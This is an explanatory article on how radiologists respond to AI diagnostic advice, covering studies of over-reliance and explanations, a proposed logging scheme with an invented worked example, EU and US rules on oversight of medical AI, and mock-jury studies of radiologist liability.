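de Jong, Paananen and Tag (2025), in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, tried to make people think by leaving out part of the explanation. Participants looked for the shortest path through a network or corrected errors in a text. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance compared with no explanation, but full ones reduced it more. When people can check an answer, making that easier may thus work better than making them do more of the work.

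Certainty displays can show readers which advice to check first, but they don't help them check it. They also work on images where the AI flags nothing. A score just below the threshold could prompt a more careful search, though the display won't help if the AI has given a cancer a very low score.

The evidence for certainty displays is mixed. Cohen and colleagues ran another puzzle experiment with 100 students. When the AI was wrong, students who saw its probabilities found the right answer 37.5% of the time, compared with 16.2% for those who saw a language model's reasons. However, the differences among the AI groups were not statistically significant (*p* = 0.055), and these two groups saw answers from different models. On the LSAT questions, probabilities didn't improve accuracy. The language model often gave wrong answers a very high probability, so its probabilities were a poor warning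 of errors.

A hospital should therefore test whether a product's certainty matches how often it is right. Bansal and colleagues had to correct their model's confidence scores before using them. Jungmann's and Agarwal's teams ran experiments with radiologists but didn't isolate the effect of showing the AI's certainty.

If an AI showed a separate result for each kind of data it used, radiologists would have a reason to check when, for example, the image and the patient's history suggested different things. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, however, separate results made people override wrong advice less often. The 240 lay participants judged whether used cars were overpriced, with AI advice based on photographs and technical details. With separate results, they overrode wrong advice 35.8% of the time instead of 41.9%, though they followed right advice 74.7% of the time instead of 69.8%.

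Participants followed the AI more when the two sources agreed, but they didn't change their behaviour when the sources disagreed. The researchers had made the AI equally accurate in both cases, so agreement was no reason for extra trust. In a real product, agreement might well mean that the advice is more reliable, in which case following it more often would make sense. But it is discouraging that participants didn't respond to disagreement, which was meant to warn them. The researchers suggest showing the separate results only when they conflict.

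The last remedy is to use the AI only after the human has finished. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, eight professional sleep scorers looked for brief awakenings in overnight recordings. They worked alone, with AI from the start, or with AI as a later check. They counted awakenings more accurately with the later check than with AI from the start, but they took longer, and most preferred having the AI from the start.

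When scorers used the AI as a later check, their median performance in finding individual awakenings was about 30% higher if the AI showed explanations than if it didn't. This supports explaining the AI's output at that stage, but doesn't measure the benefit of waiting until then to use the AI. Some of the improvement may also come from scorers agreeing with the AI. The researchers judged accuracy partly by the same clinical standard they had used to train the AI, so copying its answers could raise a scorer's measured accuracy.

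When the AI marks an image clear, consulting it after the radiologist's own reading has an advantage only if its result can't lead the radiologist to withdraw findings. In the Swedish experiment by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, AI led radiologists to withdraw many correct findings of cancer. A department could use the AI's marks only to add findings to a completed reading. That would preserve radiologists' correct findings, but also their false alarms.

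### What a department could record

A hospital can measure how AI affects its own radiologists by logging the first reading, the AI's advice and the final reading, then adding the correct diagnosis from follow-up. It can then count how often radiologists corrected an error after seeing the advice and how often they abandoned a correct reading.

Pesapane recommends writing a one-line note whenever the radiologist overrules the AI or vice versa. After a year, these notes would show where the product fails in that department. The software would also have to log cases in which both agreed, because both may have been wrong.

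Suppose a department logs 1,000 X-rays of patients who might have a fracture. These numbers are invented.

| First reading | AI's advice | Final reading | X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 830 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 40 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 30 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 45 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 15 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 40 |

Accuracy rose from 89% on the first readings to 91.5% on the final ones. Of the changes, 40 were helpful and 15 harmful, a net gain of 25 correct readings. The AI appears useful overall, but the result looks different when the department separates the changes by what the AI reported.

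| | AI marked a fracture | AI marked the image clear |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful changes | 10 missed fractures found | 30 false alarms withdrawn |
| Harmful changes | 3 false alarms added | 12 real fractures withdrawn |

When the radiologists changed their first readings, they found 10 fractures they had missed but dismissed 12 they had found, so they missed fractures in two more patients overall. The entire gain in accuracy came from 27 fewer false alarms. If a missed fracture is much worse than a false alarm, the changes may have done more harm than good.

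The department also has to allow for chance. If changes on different X-rays are independent, the difference between the numbers of helpful and harmful changes has a standard error of about the square root of their total. For all 55 changes, the net gain of 25 has a 95% interval of roughly 10 to 40. For the 22 changes involving real fractures, the net loss of two has a 95% interval from a loss of about 11 to a gain of about seven. The department can be fairly sure that overall accuracy rose, but it needs many more cases to know whether the AI causes radiologists to miss fractures.

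It could still act on the 12 withdrawn fractures. For instance, a colleague could check the X-ray whenever a radiologist wants to withdraw a finding because the AI marked the image clear. In this example, that would mean 42 extra checks per 1,000 X-rays. Each would be quick because the first reading records where the suspected fracture is, even though the AI highlighted nothing.

Findings that the log records as withdrawn need follow-up, or the department may never learn which ones were real. A harmful change doesn't necessarily mean that the radiologist acted unreasonably. Fok and Weld argue that it can be right to follow advice from a source that is usually more accurate, even if the advice turns out to be wrong. The log is therefore better suited to judging the product and the workflow than to judging individual radiologists.

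Radiologists would change some of their readings even without AI, simply because they looked twice. Those who know that AI advice will follow may also do the first reading less carefully, which would make the AI look more helpful than it is. For a random 5% of X-rays, the software could prompt a second look before showing the advice, to measure how many corrections come from the second look alone.

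## Do the rules for medical AI count explanation as a safeguard?

European Union (EU) law will require makers of medical AI to help users interpret the AI's output, and it mentions interpretation tools as one way to do this. US law exempts some software from regulation if clinicians can review the basis of its advice, but the exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images. Neither the EU nor the US clearly requires anyone to show that an explanation helps radiologists catch the AI's errors. A hospital that logs how its radiologists respond to wrong AI advice does more than the law is likely to require.

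### Information and oversight in the EU

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. These include AI products that need an outside safety assessment under EU product law, as most diagnostic imaging software does.

Article 13 of the Act requires makers to design such systems so that users can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must give the system's accuracy and known risks and, where applicable, describe what the system can do to explain its output. If the software doesn't draw a heatmap, the maker has none to describe, and the article doesn't clearly require the maker to add one.

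Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, people must be able to oversee a high-risk system "effectively". As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the maker must enable them to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, override it, and "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article names. Interpretation tools appear only as an example of what may help people read the output.

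Awareness of automation bias is a modest goal, because a radiologist can know about the bias and still be subject to it. The physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour AI course still did worse with flawed recommendations, and a mild warning about detection software didn't reduce over-reliance.

On a lenient reading of the word "effectively" in Article 14, a maker complies by supplying a manual, a warning and perhaps a heatmap, but on a strict reading, the maker must show that radiologists who use the product notice enough of its mistakes. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is still difficult to define when oversight is effective or when overseers recognize their own automation bias.

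The strict reading would at least be testable. A manufacturer could have radiologists read the same cases with and without its product, including cases the AI gets wrong, and report accuracy on those cases separately. Regulators would still have to decide how much harm from wrong advice to accept in return for better results elsewhere.

### When the duties start

Articles 13 and 14 don't bind radiology products yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and border control. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*.

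Many products will be exempt from the duties for longer. A maker that has lawfully sold one unit of a model before the deadline can keep selling that model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include some used in public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. In 2029, a radiologist could therefore be using an older AI that is exempt from Article 14 alongside a newer one that must comply with it.

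Article 4 already requires hospitals to take measures that support the development of AI literacy among their staff. Before the Omnibus, hospitals had to ensure that staff had sufficient AI literacy, but they no longer need to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. A hospital could comply by offering a course without testing whether it changes how radiologists respond to wrong AI advice.

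The European Commission may also narrow these duties before they take effect. By 2 August 2027, it must specify where existing product law already gives equal or better protection, so that makers can skip the overlapping parts of the AI Act. It can limit Articles 13 and 14, among others, but must not lower the overall level of protection.

A separate European Commission proposal would go further. As part of a reform of the medical device rules, the *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules*, published on 16 December 2025, would move medical devices from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's list of product laws. The law firm Simmons & Simmons explains in *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* that the high-risk requirements would then no longer apply to medical devices unless the Commission adopted a further act applying them.

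The European Parliament backed this move on 26 March 2026, according to Medical Device Network, but the final Omnibus moved only machinery and left medical devices in Section A. Parliament's health committee adopted its position on the separate proposal on 3 December 2026, by 28 votes to 3 with 6 abstentions.

Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that the committee wants to remove requirements that appear in both the AI Act and the device rules. The Commission would instead write tailored rules for medical AI, and health institutions would still have to follow rules on documentation and human oversight of high-risk devices. The full Parliament was due to vote between 14 and 17 December and could then begin talks with the Council, which represents the member states' governments. The 2 August 2028 date still applies until the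 two agree.

### A right to explanation that mostly misses radiology

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions made with AI, but only if the system is high-risk and listed in Annex III (European Commission, *Article 86*). Ordinary imaging software is high-risk because it is a medical device, not because it is listed in Annex III, so a woman recalled after an AI-assisted mammogram normally has no right to an explanation under Article 86.

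Emergency care may be an exception, because Annex III includes systems for triaging emergency patients. Software that moves a suspected brain bleed to the top of a radiologist's worklist might count as such a system, although it ranks scans rather than arriving patients.

Even where Article 86 applies, it wouldn't help a radiologist check the AI's advice, because the explanation it requires goes to the affected person after the decision. That explanation covers the AI's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision, so a hospital could provide it without knowing which part of the image the AI had used.

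### The American test of independent review

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded some software that advises clinicians from the definition of a device. The FDA explains how it applies that law in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). It issued a revised version on 6 January 2026 and replaced it on 29 January, according to Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026).

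To escape regulation, software must meet four conditions:

1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from certain other medical equipment.
2. It works with medical information such as patient records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they need not rely primarily on them.

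Under the fourth condition, an explanation counts as a safeguard. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state the intended use, the intended patients, the required inputs and, in plain language, how developers built and validated the algorithm. The National Law Review adds that the output should include patient-specific information.

But imaging AI already fails the first condition, so a maker can't avoid regulation by adding a heatmap to a mammography product, however good the heatmap is. Drawing the line there is sensible, even if lawmakers did it for other reasons. A doctor can look up the guideline behind a drug recommendation and compare it with the patient's record, but a radiologist can't look up why a network gave a cluster of pixels a score of 35.

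The line depends on the software's input, which can produce odd results. A language model that works from a radiologist's written description of a scan, like one of the two in the Seoul experiment, might meet the first condition, though it would still have to meet the other three. But the radiologist would have to check its diagnosis against the scan, just as with a model that analyses the images directly.

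### Two revisions, compared with the evidence

The FDA made two changes in 2026 that bear on how people use advice. Unregulated software previously had to offer a list of options, but the agency now won't enforce that requirement when only one recommendation is clinically appropriate, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. Spitzer's study gives little support to the old rule, although a list sounds safer because it leaves the choice to the doctor. When GPT-4's first diagnosis was wrong, the radiologists in the study did worst with a list.

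The second change is that software for urgent decisions may fail the fourth condition, because a clinician may have no time to review the basis of the advice. This is consistent with the maze experiments, in which an explanation reduced over-reliance only when it made checking easy enough to be worthwhile. A long justification wouldn't do that if nobody had time to read it. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA still hasn't defined which decisions are time-critical.

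The fourth condition still concerns what clinicians can review, whether or not they do. In the 2023 mammography experiment, most readers could open the chart of case attributes but rarely did.

### Informing readers and proving that it helps

In 2024, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published non-binding guiding principles on the transparency of machine-learning medical devices. They describe transparency as clear communication of a device's intended use, development, performance and, when available, its logic. Explaining an individual output is therefore only one part of transparency, and the phrase "when available" allows for devices that can't do it. The principles also recommend designing the information for the people who will use it.

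In an earlier set of principles, published in 2021, the same three regulators asked developers to focus on how well people and AI perform together, rather than on the AI alone. This focus is closer to what the experiments measure, but these principles are not binding either.

The strongest requirement for evidence is in an ordinary device regulation. For software that both detects and diagnoses abnormalities on medical images, US rules (21 CFR 892.2090) require test results showing that readers perform better with the device. The requirement applies to the product as a whole, so a maker can meet it without finding out whether the heatmap helped or whether readers got worse on the cases the AI missed.

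| Rule | What it requires | Proof that readers decide better? |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 4 | Measures to support staff's AI literacy | No |
| EU, Article 13 | Output users can interpret, with instructions | No |
| EU, Article 14 | A system people can oversee effectively | Depends on the reading |
| EU, Article 86 | An explanation for the affected person | No |
| US exemption for decision support | Advice whose basis clinicians can review | No |
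| US rule for detection and diagnosis software | Better reading with the device | Yes, for the device as a whole |

Evidence gathered before a product is sold may also no longer hold once a hospital installs it. On 3 December 2026, the non-profit ECRI (2026) announced an FDA contract to track how AI devices perform in US hospitals. The FDA has authorized more than 1,600 such devices. ECRI plans to analyse 12 months of data and publish the results. Its announcement describes measuring the devices, but doesn't mention whether hospitals will also record what radiologists decided before they saw the AI's advice.

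### When the AI found what the radiologist missed

Article 14 requires that people be able to override an AI, but a radiologist in the United States may also wonder how a jury would judge that decision. Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues tested this in an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that more than 1,300 participants judged a radiologist who had missed an abnormality, and were harsher if an AI had found it.

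*AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, from AZmed, a company that sells radiology AI, is the source of the exact figures here. It describes 1,334 US adults who read about a missed brain bleed or a missed lung cancer. For the bleed, 72.9% of readers held the radiologist liable if the AI had flagged it and 50.0% if the AI had missed it too. For the cancer, the figures were 78.7% and 63.5%. If the five versions of each story had equal numbers of readers, the 95% intervals for these differences are roughly 12 to 34 percentage points for the bleed and 4 to 26 for the cancer.

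Some participants were also told how often the AI was wrong. When they read that half of its alarms were false, the share who held the radiologist liable for missing the bleed fell from 72.9% to 48.8%, eliminating the penalty for disagreeing with the AI. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* also reports that participants judged the radiologist less harshly when given error rates.

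In breast screening, the share of false alarms would be even higher. If the AI in the Swedish experiment by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues had the same error rates in a population with eight cancers per 1,000 women, nearly nine in ten women it flagged would not have cancer. Telling a jury this might help a radiologist who had dismissed a correct flag. It could also mislead the jury, because a region with a very high score is much more likely to be cancer than the average flagged region.

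So information about error rates may affect how others judge radiologists' decisions, though experiments have hardly tested whether it improves those decisions. But the participants were reading short stories, without hearing expert witnesses or deliberating with other jurors.

### Why agreeing can be the safer choice

Suppose a radiologist cares only about their own costs. They think a spot on the image has a probability *p* of being disease. If they dismiss it and it is disease, a jury holds them liable with probability *ℓ*, at a cost *L*. An unnecessary follow-up costs them *F*. Dismissing the spot is then the cheaper choice if

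*p* < *F* / (*ℓL*)

If *ℓ* rises from 50.0% to 72.9% because the AI flagged the spot, this threshold falls by about 31%. A radiologist who would dismiss an unflagged spot if the chance of disease were below 2% would dismiss a flagged one only if the chance were below about 1.4%. This assumes that patients are equally likely to sue in both cases and that real jurors react like the participants.

An explanation can change *p* but not *ℓ*. If the heatmap highlights a rib, the radiologist may rightly conclude that the flag is probably false. But if the patient turns out to have cancer, the jury will hear that the AI was right and won't hear about the many false alarms the radiologist correctly dismissed, because those don't come to court. A saved heatmap could hurt the radiologist's defense by showing the jury where the radiologist should have looked.

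The incentive also applies when the AI marks nothing. A radiologist who misses a cancer that the AI also missed faces less blame than one who misses it after overruling the AI, and so has less reason to search an image with no flags. Some pressure to take a flag seriously is useful, since the AI may have detected something the radiologist didn't, but the pressure is just as strong when the flag is wrong.

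Nobody has shown how much these incentives change real readings. The clearest hint is that telling radiologists the AI's results would be deleted had a small and uncertain effect.

A change in workflow might reduce the pressure. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* describes a follow-up by Bernstein's team in which nearly 300 mock jurors judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed on a CT scan. Nearly 75% said the radiologist had failed in their duty of care if they had read the scan only once, with the AI's result, but only 53% did if the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the result. With about 150 people per group, the 95% interval for the difference is roughly 11 to 33 percentage points.

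The patient suffered the same harm in both versions, so the second reading protected only the radiologist. Still, a radiologist who feels safer after recording an independent reading may be more willing to overrule the AI when it wrongly flags a scan. AJMC (2026) cautions that the result may not predict real trials, and that nobody knows whether reading twice also reduces liability when the AI misses the abnormality.

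Recording both readings could also create legal risk. A department could use the log to measure how often its radiologists withdraw correct findings, but the same log would identify each patient involved, and a lawyer might ask to see it.
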